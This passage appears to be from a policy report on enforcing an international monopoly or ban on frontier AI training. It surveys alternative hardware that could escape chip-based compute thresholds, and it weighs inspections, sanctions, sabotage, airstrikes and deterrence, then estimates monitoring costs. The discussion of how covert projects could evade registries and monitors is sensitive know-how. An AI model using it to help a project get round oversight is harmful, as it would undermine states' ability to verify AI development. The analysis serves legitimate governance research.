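The new definition seems to have covered the chips that buyers wanted, since *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that they moved from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. But the definition judges each chip separately, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls cannot detect someone combining many weaker chips.

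### Ordinary processors, programmable chips and custom accelerators

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary software. CPUs are slow at AI because they have far fewer arithmetic circuits than GPUs, but designers have begun to add circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that the US rules covered some CPUs, probably by accident. Three Tachyum models, along with Tesla's D1 chip, might need a full licence for export to China, and 13 of Intel's data-center CPUs might need an expedited one. These findings rely on the makers' data sheets.

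According to CSET, companies use CPUs mainly to run finished models. CPUs can also train models. In 2024 Japanese researchers trained Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters, on about 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 processors of the Fugaku supercomputer, which has no GPUs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, three times the threshold at which MIRI's draft requires approval. In 2022 a Chinese team reported training speeds above 10¹⁸ operations a second on a Sunway supercomputer with processors designed in China. At that speed, 100 days would give almost 10²⁵ FLOP, although the team was measuring speed and did not train a model to completion. Both machines are national supercomputers that fill large halls, and foreign specialists knew about both.

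A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can rearrange its circuits after buying it. This flexibility makes it slower than a chip with fixed circuits. Intel claimed 143 trillion 8-bit operations a second for an FPGA it designed for AI, about 7% of an H100's performance on the US measure. Researchers have run a 7-billion-parameter language model on an FPGA, but no one seems to have trained a large model on FPGAs.

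Custom accelerators are the only alternative to GPUs that has trained frontier models. Google trains its Gemini models on its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 of its Ascend chips, using 13.2 trillion tokens. That is about 10²⁵ FLOP by the same rule of thumb. Any sensible rule for AI chips would cover these products, and they need the same advanced fabs and usually the same high-bandwidth memory as GPUs. But a new design can appear quickly once the fabs exist. Google put its first TPU into data centers about 15 months after starting the project.

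### Analog and photonic chips

In an ordinary computer, much of the energy goes into moving numbers between the memory and the processor. Analog in-memory chips avoid this by storing each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When the chip applies a voltage to a device, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance, so the device multiplies the two numbers. Wires that join many devices add up their currents.

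In 2023 IBM researchers used five analog chips to run a speech-recognition model with 45 million parameters, about 0.1% of the size of the largest models that fit on a gaming card. Training is much harder because it needs a huge number of small, precise changes to the stored values, and the devices drift over time and respond unevenly to each change. Researchers have trained only small networks directly on analog hardware.

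Photonic chips multiply with light. A beam's brightness represents one number, a component dims the beam in proportion to a second, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. In *Nature* in 2025, the company Lightmatter reported a processor that ran well-known image and language models and performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 7% of an H100's speed. It drew roughly 80 watts, so it performed 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100. It was therefore less efficient than a GPU that had been on sale for over two years, although companies promote light-based computing mainly for its efficiency. Training with light is about as advanced as training on analog chips. A group at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that it had trained optical networks with millions of parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or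 more.

### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They keep memory and processing together, and in many designs the artificial neurons do nothing until they receive a pulse called a spike. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such chips because an operation triggered by a spike has no exact equivalent in FLOP.

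Their main example is IBM's NorthPole chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model at 28,356 tokens a second while drawing 672 watts, or about 42 tokens a second per watt. An H100 GPU produced 0.58, so NorthPole appears to be about 73 times as efficient. But the H100 was answering one request at a time while NorthPole was handling 28, and a GPU is far more efficient when it processes many requests together. The GPU also used more precise numbers, which take more energy to process. The comparison is fair when each user wants the fastest possible answer, but it overstates NorthPole's advantage for most other work.

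NorthPole is also weak evidence that the operations of such chips can't be counted, because it doesn't use spikes and IBM gives its speed as a little over 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about a tenth of an H100's speed on the US measure. Each card has only 192 megabytes of memory, and the chip is designed to run models, not train them.

Intel's Loihi 2 does use spikes. Kashif and colleagues cite a result in which it recognised a handwritten digit using about 0.0025 millijoules. GPUs needed 10 to 30 millijoules for similar accuracy, at least 4,000 times as much, but the task is so small that a pocket calculator's processor could handle it. The larger spiking language models are still trained on ordinary hardware. The Chinese Academy of Sciences trained its SpikingBrain models, the largest with 76 billion parameters, on Chinese-made GPUs.

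The more serious worry in the paper is that some neuromorphic chips keep learning while in use. A rule that counts the FLOP in a training run assumes that training has a beginning and an end, which may not be true of these chips. But nobody has yet shown a chip learning this way at close to the size of a modern language model.

### Thermodynamic chips, quantum computers and living neurons

Thermodynamic chips are much further from practical use. They use the random jiggling of electrons, which ordinary chips suppress, to generate random samples for certain kinds of AI model. In a 2025 experiment, the company Normal Computing used a device with eight units to invert eight-by-eight grids of numbers, which a phone can do easily. The start-up Extropic has claimed that its designs could use about 10,000 times less energy than GPUs, but that figure comes from a simulation of a simple image-generation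 task.

Quantum computers store information in quantum states and can solve certain problems, such as simulating molecules, far faster than any known method on ordinary machines. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for training neural networks, and without one, quantum computers are far too slow for this. A future error-corrected machine with 1,000 reliable qubits (its basic units of information), each performing a million operations a second, would perform a billion operations a second, a millionth of an H100's speed. Loading trillions of words of training data into a quantum state would also take so long that it could cancel any gain. Several companies have announced AI results that involve quantum hardware, but in these the quantum processor ran a small part of the model and ordinary chips ran the rest.

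The Australian company Cortical Labs grows living neurons on a grid of electrodes. In 2022 its researchers reported that a culture of about 800,000 cells had learned to play the video game Pong slightly better than chance. Since 2025 the company has sold a boxed version that keeps the cells alive for up to six months. A trained culture dies, and no one can copy what it has learned into another, so a developer would have to train each culture separately.

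| Hardware | Who could make it | What a large installation would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs and FPGAs | Fabs that make server chips | Thousands of servers and megawatts of power |
| Custom accelerators | Advanced fabs, with high-bandwidth memory | The same as a GPU data center |
| Analog chips | Older fabs with extra steps for the memory devices | Unusual wafer orders, less heat |
| Photonic chips | Older fabs for the optical parts, newer ones for the electronics beside them | Large orders for lasers and optical parts |
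| Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips | Fabs that make ordinary chips | Large wafer orders, possibly little heat |
| Quantum computers | A few specialised laboratories | Refrigerators near absolute zero, or vacuum and laser systems |
| Living neurons | Cell-culture laboratories | Incubators and constant orders for cells and nutrients |

### How to write a broader rule

The simplest rule is a list of regulated products, but a maker can avoid it by releasing a new product. Scher and colleagues found no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so their limit on clusters counts any chip that could train or run AI. Their FLOP thresholds apply to training on any hardware. They count either the equivalent 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't shrink the total by using less precise numbers.

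This would catch ordinary servers. One of Intel's 64-core CPUs can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each clock cycle. Its total processing performance is about 2,000 at its base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second, and about 3,000 at its faster "boost" speed. One of the US cut-offs is 2,400, so whether the CPU exceeds it depends on which speed the regulator uses. CSET notes that the government had not said. At boost speed, 84 of these CPUs would exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They would fit in 42 servers, two to a server, and many hospitals, banks and universities have that many.

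Counting every kind of operation would, in principle, cover spiking and analog chips, but it would also cover machines that cannot do AI. A Bitcoin-mining machine performs a few thousand simple operations for each of its roughly 200 trillion guesses a second, so it would count as the equal of hundreds of H100s. The US measure avoids this problem by counting only multiply-and-add steps, so it fits poorly with devices that don't work by multiplying numbers, such as thermodynamic chips. Regulators could add each new kind of device to the rule, but only after someone had noticed it.

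A threshold on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, makes sense because AI chips often wait for data. The United States already restricts exports of high-bandwidth memory, and it tells fabs to look more closely at any design that combines this memory with more than 50 billion transistors. Few CPUs use this type of memory, so the extra scrutiny doesn't apply to most of them. A bandwidth threshold would rank a NorthPole card above an H100, because the card reads its on-chip memory at 13 terabytes a second, about four times the H100's rate, though it does a tenth as much arithmetic. The threshold would also cover top gaming cards and some processors built for scientific simulation.

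Energy use is the hardest quantity to hide, but also the least specific to AI. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 22 kilowatts, so a limit at that level would also cover restaurants and small workshops. The limit would also allow more computing as hardware became more efficient. There is no evidence that NorthPole's claimed advantage applies to training, but if it did, a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 55 kilowatts instead of 4 megawatts. Kashif and colleagues propose that makers publish the energy a chip uses for each answer on a standard test. A monopolist could use those figures to decide which devices were worth watching, but not to find out how many exist.

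They also suggest a measure that needs no count of operations:

weight-change ratio = connections changed in a period ÷ all connections in the model

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a signal whenever a connection changes. These signals are rare when a chip only runs a finished model, so a sudden rise means that it is learning. This method suits chips that learn continuously, but the monopolist would have to control how the chip is built to trust its log of the signals.

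The last option is to regulate what a model can do, whatever hardware produced it. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the finished model is too late for a monopolist who wants to stop it from being built, and a covert project would never submit its model for testing. A broad definition of capability would also cover harmless software. Scher and colleagues concede that their own definition of AI may include spellcheckers.

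### How long before an alternative matures?

On present evidence, no hardware other than conventional digital chips is close to being usable for large-scale training. The models that have been run on analog and photonic hardware are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than frontier models, and those trained on it are smaller still. A serious project would need years of open research, its own software, and suppliers of unusual parts. Kashif and colleagues, who want regulators to take neuromorphic chips seriously, describe the chips' supply chain as "juvenile", with small production runs and high engineering costs.

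In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect monitoring of hardware to remain relevant "regardless of how the relative costs of inputs change or how AI paradigms evolve", because AI always needs hardware to run on and specialised hardware greatly outperforms the rest. They add a caveat about the best consumer graphics cards. The claim is plausible, but the report does not test it against a new kind of chip. It tests its proposals against four other pessimistic assumptions, including efficient training across scattered sites and rapid algorithmic progress. Photonic chips would still be hardware, but a monopolist would have to find the factories that make them, write new rules and design new instruments.

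This reassurance is weak because a permanent monopoly has to last so long. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet, which persuaded many researchers to adopt GPUs, trained on two gaming cards. Ten years later OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as many GPUs to train GPT-4. GPUs already had a market in video games, so an alternative that starts in a laboratory would probably take longer to reach that scale, but it could still do so within a fifty-year planning period.

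A ban would also lower the performance that a new type of chip needs to be useful. At present it has to beat Nvidia's chips to attract customers, and most fail. Governments excluded by the monopoly would instead compare it with having nothing. Nobody today would buy a device that trained at 1% of an H100's speed, and a 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 290,000 of them. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement to 10²³ FLOP, 2,900 would be enough.

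Some evidence suggests that controls encourage substitutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that further controls on compute would give rival countries more reason to develop an "alternative computing ecosystem". CSET expects that Chinese companies that now prefer American CPUs may turn to domestic designers such as Loongson for fear of being cut off. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, so a large market could switch. However, these substitutes are conventional chips from conventional fabs, so they offer little evidence about whether the same pressure could make an exotic technology work.

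MIRI's draft is meant to stop alternatives before they mature. Its research ban also covers better AI chips and new ways of making them, and could extend to brain-inspired AI or other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The head of its technical body could immediately change the limit on cluster size for up to 30 days without governments' agreement. The United States took a year to close the gap in its first definition, even though Nvidia was selling the modified chips openly. Quick amendments help only with hardware that the monopolist knows about. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with common equipment could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

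Building thousands of working machines would be harder to hide than building one laboratory device, but whether the monopolist noticed would depend on what it monitored. Ordinary fabs could make analog, neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips, and a registry that lists only AI chips would not include them. Inspectors inside the fabs might notice large orders for unfamiliar designs, provided the monopolist had access to every fab that could make them and staff who could recognise a kind of computer that did not exist when the rules were written.

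## What happens when a violation is found?

After finding a covert project, the monopolist has to stop it. In a country whose government cooperates, police could search the building, take away the chips and arrest the owners. Projects that a government runs or protects would be harder to stop. The monopolist would have to put pressure on that government, starting with a demand for inspection. If that failed, the monopolist could cut off chips and services, impose economic sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it. Each step is generally riskier than the last, and there is little time to act, since a training run may last only 100 days.

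### Inspection demands and cut-offs

Demanding an inspection is easy, but it works only if the government wants to be believed or cannot refuse. The IAEA has formally used its power to call a special inspection only twice. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one to clear up what the previous regime had done. In 1993 North Korea refused one and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled a secret nuclear programme in Iraq after 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war and had accepted them as a condition of the ceasefire.

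Cutting off supplies works best on countries that depend on the enforcer. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to give up a plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. In 1988 it made Taiwan end its nuclear weapons research after an informant inside the programme exposed it. Both countries relied on American military protection.

China can retaliate against export restrictions. In late May 2025, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, which was already limiting exports of the rare-earth magnets that carmakers need. The United States lifted the software restrictions about five weeks later, as part of a deal to restore the supply of magnets. Export restrictions also reduce sales for the enforcer's own companies. When the United States blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

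### Sanctions

Gary Hufbauer and colleagues at the Peterson Institute examined 204 uses of economic sanctions since the First World War and judged about a third at least partly successful. About half succeeded when the goal was modest, such as freeing a prisoner, and about 30% when the goal was a major policy change. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study and accepted only five. He often rejected a case because he thought military force explained the result.

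Sanctions have sometimes helped to bring about even a major change of policy, such as giving up a weapons programme. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992, and Libya renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003. Sanctions also helped to bring Iran to a 2015 agreement, under which it gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

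Sanctions took 11 years to change Libya's policy, and UN sanctions took almost nine years to bring about the agreement with Iran. They could punish a covert project or discourage a government from starting one, but they would almost certainly be too slow to interrupt a training run. They would also be far more expensive to impose on China than on Libya or Iran, because China traded about $580 billion worth of goods with the United States in 2024. MIRI's draft treaty includes sanctions and visa bans, but Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China would apply them together.

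### Sabotage

Sabotage is quicker than sanctions and may leave no proof of who did it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced them and by 2013 had installed about twice as many centrifuges as it had before the attack.

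An AI project might recover even faster, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. They would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier checkpoint. MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but never stopped either, though the sample was small.

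Delaney, however, argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a government that suspects someone has tampered with its model may not dare to use it for military purposes. Sabotage could then be worth more than the weeks of training it destroys. But a monopolist would have to repeat the sabotage for as long as the other government kept trying to train a model, and each attack would give that government a reason to retaliate.

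### Military strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MIRI's later draft treaty allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort.

The two clearest precedents are Israeli air strikes. On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel lost no aircraft, but the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq then began a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, and outsiders learned its true scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some historians think the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs and that the strike made Iraq try harder to get them. In September 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor in Syria. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no sign that it has rebuilt the reactor.

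The attacks on Iran have been much larger. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025 and began a second war in late February 2026. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the first campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any bombed site. The strikes have therefore kept the known plants out of use for well over a year.

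The strikes have also left the IAEA unable to see most of what remains. Inspectors cannot account for 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. If a monopolist bombed an AI project, copies of the model could survive, as the uranium may have, and would be far easier to hide.

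Data centers are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services sites in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-suppression systems. An attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling only its cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

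The attack on Amazon's sites suggests that a monopolist could disable a large data center. But Iran, which is far weaker than the United States, was able to damage an American company's data centers, so a monopolist's own sites abroad would be exposed too. Small projects, however, could occupy ordinary city buildings, and bombing one could kill many people who had nothing to do with AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

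The best-known plan for restraining AI by threat comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to build superintelligence alone, rival great powers would sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that kept control of the system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter every state from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

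They think something like this will happen anyway and want to make it safer. States would agree on a ladder of escalation, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes, so that each side had a chance to back down. States would also build data centers far from cities and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

Critics doubt that anyone could tell when to act. The main trigger in the plan is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this process might move too fast for rivals to respond, and that companies are approaching it in small steps, none of which clearly crosses a line. It also finds the plan circular, because states need inspections to know when to carry out a threat, but need a credible threat to win the inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most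 projections give the process months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested that threat.

Mazarr, who works at RAND, questions in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* whether the attackers could do enough damage. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that their supply chain is fragile. Both could be right, since a few successful attacks might cause a long delay without ending a programme. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if developers learned to resist sabotage, only missile strikes would remain a threat. If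 better algorithms made big data centers unnecessary, attackers would have no obvious targets.

Mazarr's greatest worry is a "hair-trigger" balance in which each side watches the other with growing paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this danger is real but say the race to superintelligence would create it with or without their plan. Mazarr instead wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over restricting anyone's progress. Both alternatives depend on AI progressing gradually enough that no single advance is decisive.

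Delaney splits the prediction into three parts. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a US superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, 60% that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and 60% that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, but in his breakdown the threat works only if all three things happen.

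### Why a monopolist could not rely on mutual threats

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their scheme to prevent an AI monopoly. It assumes that each side can strike the other, and the first target would be the state trying to become a monopolist. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such an arrangement is stable only if every side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. A monopolist would want to keep both to itself.

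To secure its monopoly, a state would have to protect its own data centers so well that rivals could no longer threaten them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could read such protection as a drastic escalation. The state might therefore be in most danger before its monopoly was secure, when rivals could see that they were losing the ability to threaten it but could still attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing rivals that it would not use its AI to trample them. It would be hard to convince them of this while permanently forbidding them to build their own AI.

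One of MIRI's criticisms could still help a monopolist. MIRI suggests setting the trigger earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of compute, because outsiders can watch those more easily than AI research. A monopolist would already be watching both. An earlier trigger would give it more time to respond, but it would also be threatening countries over factories and data centers with many peaceful uses.

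### Nuclear-armed states

Any of the nine states with nuclear weapons can refuse inspection and make an attack on it extremely dangerous. In 1963 and 1964 the US government considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite the US deliberations as a precedent.

North Korea shows that even conventional weapons can protect a nuclear programme from attack until the bomb is ready. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the Yongbyon reactor, which could supply plutonium. American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The two governments instead signed an agreement that froze plutonium production until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea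 left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Despite years of UN sanctions, outside analysts now estimate that it has about 50 warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for when a first strike on a nuclear-armed rival is worthwhile. It pays only if success is worth at least:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is what the attacker loses by striking, D is what it loses in a nuclear war, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. Suppose I is 1 unit and D is 1,000. The strike must then be worth 112 units if it has a 90% chance of success, and 11 if it has a 99% chance. Against a state without nuclear weapons, D is zero in this formula, and a strike with a 90% chance of success need only be worth 1.1.

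A monopolist might bomb only the data center and hope the other state would not answer with nuclear weapons. Limited attacks between nuclear powers have stayed limited before. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's territory, including air bases, for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. But a permanent monopolist might have to risk nuclear war many times. If each strike had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, ten strikes would together have about an 18% chance.

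Better AI might weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent, and Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine it altogether. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this before dozens of warheads were launched, partly because governments can keep their command systems off outside networks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and that weaker states that were falling behind might let machines make launch decisions. A monopolist's growing lead could therefore make an excluded nuclear power more dangerous to confront.

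The monopolist would probably have to bargain with a nuclear power that refused to submit, or offer it a share of control. MIRI's draft treaty starts with shared control, under joint US-Chinese leadership. If every nuclear power that refused to submit got a share, the monopoly would have several owners, each of which could leave.

### False accusations

Enforcers have also attacked countries over violations that were never proven. On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which US officials had linked to chemical weapons partly because of a soil sample. The factory made medicines, and the US government never produced convincing proof of its claim. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors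 found no stockpiles, and nearly 4,500 American troops had died there by the end of 2011.

Evidence about AI could be just as ambiguous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a push toward superintelligence. If officials believe missing a real project would be fatal, they have a strong reason to strike before they are sure.

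A simple rule shows how strong that reason can be. An enforcer that weighs only the two possible mistakes should act when the probability of a violation exceeds:

H ÷ (H + B)

If leaving a real project alone would do nine times as much harm as acting against an innocent target, the enforcer should act when the probability of a violation reaches 10%, even though nine out of ten targets at that level of suspicion would be innocent. A monopolist that could lose everything to one covert project would consider the harm of leaving it alone very high. Milder steps do less harm to the innocent, so it makes sense to demand an inspection on weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before a strike.

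Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action when the tools used to monitor an owner can also be used to punish it. Suppose three reviewers, voting independently, each approve 90% of justified actions and 10% of unjustified ones. If an action needs two of the three votes, 97% of justified actions and 3% of unjustified ones pass. If it needs all three, those shares fall to 73% and 0.1%. Approval is harder to get from the UN Security Council, to which the IAEA's board referred Iran's case in September 2026, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

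These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Before the Iraq war, several governments' intelligence services shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and much of the American case about mobile weapons laboratories came from a single informant, known as Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed. Under a monopoly, the reviewers would probably depend on the monopolist for both their evidence and their appointments, in which case a second or third signature would do little to protect an innocent country.

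## What would it cost each year?

The monopolist would have to pay for inspectors, satellites and strike forces every year for as long as the monopoly lasted. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this annual cost. The budget in the forum post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* would pay for a political campaign to win a ban, not for enforcing the ban afterwards.

Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, estimates that an AI organisation that enforced standards would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. He inferred this from the budgets of 20 international bodies, which ranged from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. The estimate assumes that members would join willingly, and Curl thinks their reluctance to give up control would be a bigger obstacle than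 money.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) estimated that inspecting AI chips would cost about 0.006% of world output a year. He estimated that nuclear inspections cost 0.002%, because they interrupt the average plant for two days a year. He gave no total in dollars, but 0.006% of today's world output of about $120 trillion is roughly $7 billion. His estimate for AI chips is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats them as if they produced the whole world economy. Baker warns that all these numbers are extremely rough.

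He also assumed that a violation would take at least 10,000 chips running for a year. His formula shows how much depends on that assumption:

chips to examine each year = F × ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Suppose the register lists 31 million chips and inspectors complete a round of checks every 100 days, the length of a training run. To have a 90% chance of catching the diversion of 290,000 H100s, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have to examine about 900 chips a year. For 2,900 H100s, or 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to examine 90,000, and for 29 H100s, or 10²³ FLOP, nine million.

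### What existing inspectors cost

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. Planned work that still lacks funding would bring the total to €223.7 million. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and bought over 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA says its inspectors covered more than 1,300 sites in 2024.

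These figures work out to between €130,000 and €170,000 per site. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days on site in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so each day costs about €12,000, or $14,000. That is far more than an inspector earns, because the budget also pays for laboratories, analysts, equipment and headquarters. The agency has a little under 300 inspectors, each spending about 50 days a year on site. Keeping inspectors permanently at a data center would require far more staff.

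| Body or activity | Approximate cost per year | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear verification | €171 million | About 3,000 verifications at 1,300 sites |
| Nuclear test-ban monitoring | $130 million | About 300 sensor stations and a data center |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | €85 million | About 200 inspections of chemical plants, and other work |
| US AI testing centre, CAISI | $15 million | Tests of AI models |
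| US intelligence agencies | Over $100 billion | Spying and analysis for every purpose |
| Private anti-money-laundering compliance | $206 billion | Customer checks, transaction records and reports |

The test-ban network can cover the whole planet cheaply because distant instruments can record the seismic waves from an underground explosion. A training run has no equivalent signal. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that even a limited version of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would need $26 million a year, and CAISI does no policing.

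The money-laundering figure comes from a 2023 estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so benefits from a high estimate. Banks and other companies pay nearly all of this cost. Detection is still not very good, since a 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A monopolist could likewise make chip sellers and data centers pay for keeping records, but the records might not expose a determined covert project.

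Inspection bodies also have trouble getting the money they need. The IAEA's member states froze its regular budget for 2026 at the 2025 level, without allowing for inflation, while the amount of nuclear material it monitors keeps growing. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. A monopolist would not depend on dues from the states it policed, but its own taxpayers would have to approve or at least tolerate the spending every year.

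### Building an estimate

The estimate below is original arithmetic that no published study has checked:

annual cost = checks at declared sites + re-running a sample of workloads + searching for hidden sites + tracking chips and fabs + response forces + lost benefits from blocked AI

Several inputs are guesses, so each term has a low and a high figure for each of the three regimes. The low figures assume cooperative owners and light checks, and the high ones assume resistance.

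Checking declared sites is the easiest part of the cost to estimate from experience. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide. At the IAEA's cost of about $200,000 a site, checking 1,000 sites would cost $0.2 billion a year. Keeping two inspectors at each site every day of the year would raise that to about $10 million a site, or $10 billion in total. Cameras would add little because, as Baker and colleagues note, data centers already have them.

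Monitoring small clusters would mean inspecting many more sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as ready to use now but labour-intensive and hard to scale. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to visit even fairly small data centers, because training could be scattered across sites. If 1% of AI chips were outside large data centers in groups of 16, there would be roughly 20,000 groups, and one inspector-day at each would cost $0.3 billion. If the share were 10%, there would be about 200,000 groups, and inspecting them would come to $40 billion at the IAEA's cost per site.

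An all-hardware regime would also need monitoring software on about 5.3 billion phones, consoles and graphics cards. This would cost $27 billion a year at $5 per device, or $265 billion at $50, which is about the price of a home antivirus subscription. Ordinary office computers would add to both figures.

The cost of re-running workloads depends on how much of the world's computing inspectors repeat. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If inspectors repeat 1% of the work on equally expensive hardware, the cost is:

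$725 billion × 1% = $7.25 billion

The sum could be too high, because the $725 billion includes spending on buildings and on computing unrelated to AI, or too low, because it leaves out other companies' spending and the electricity for the repeated work.

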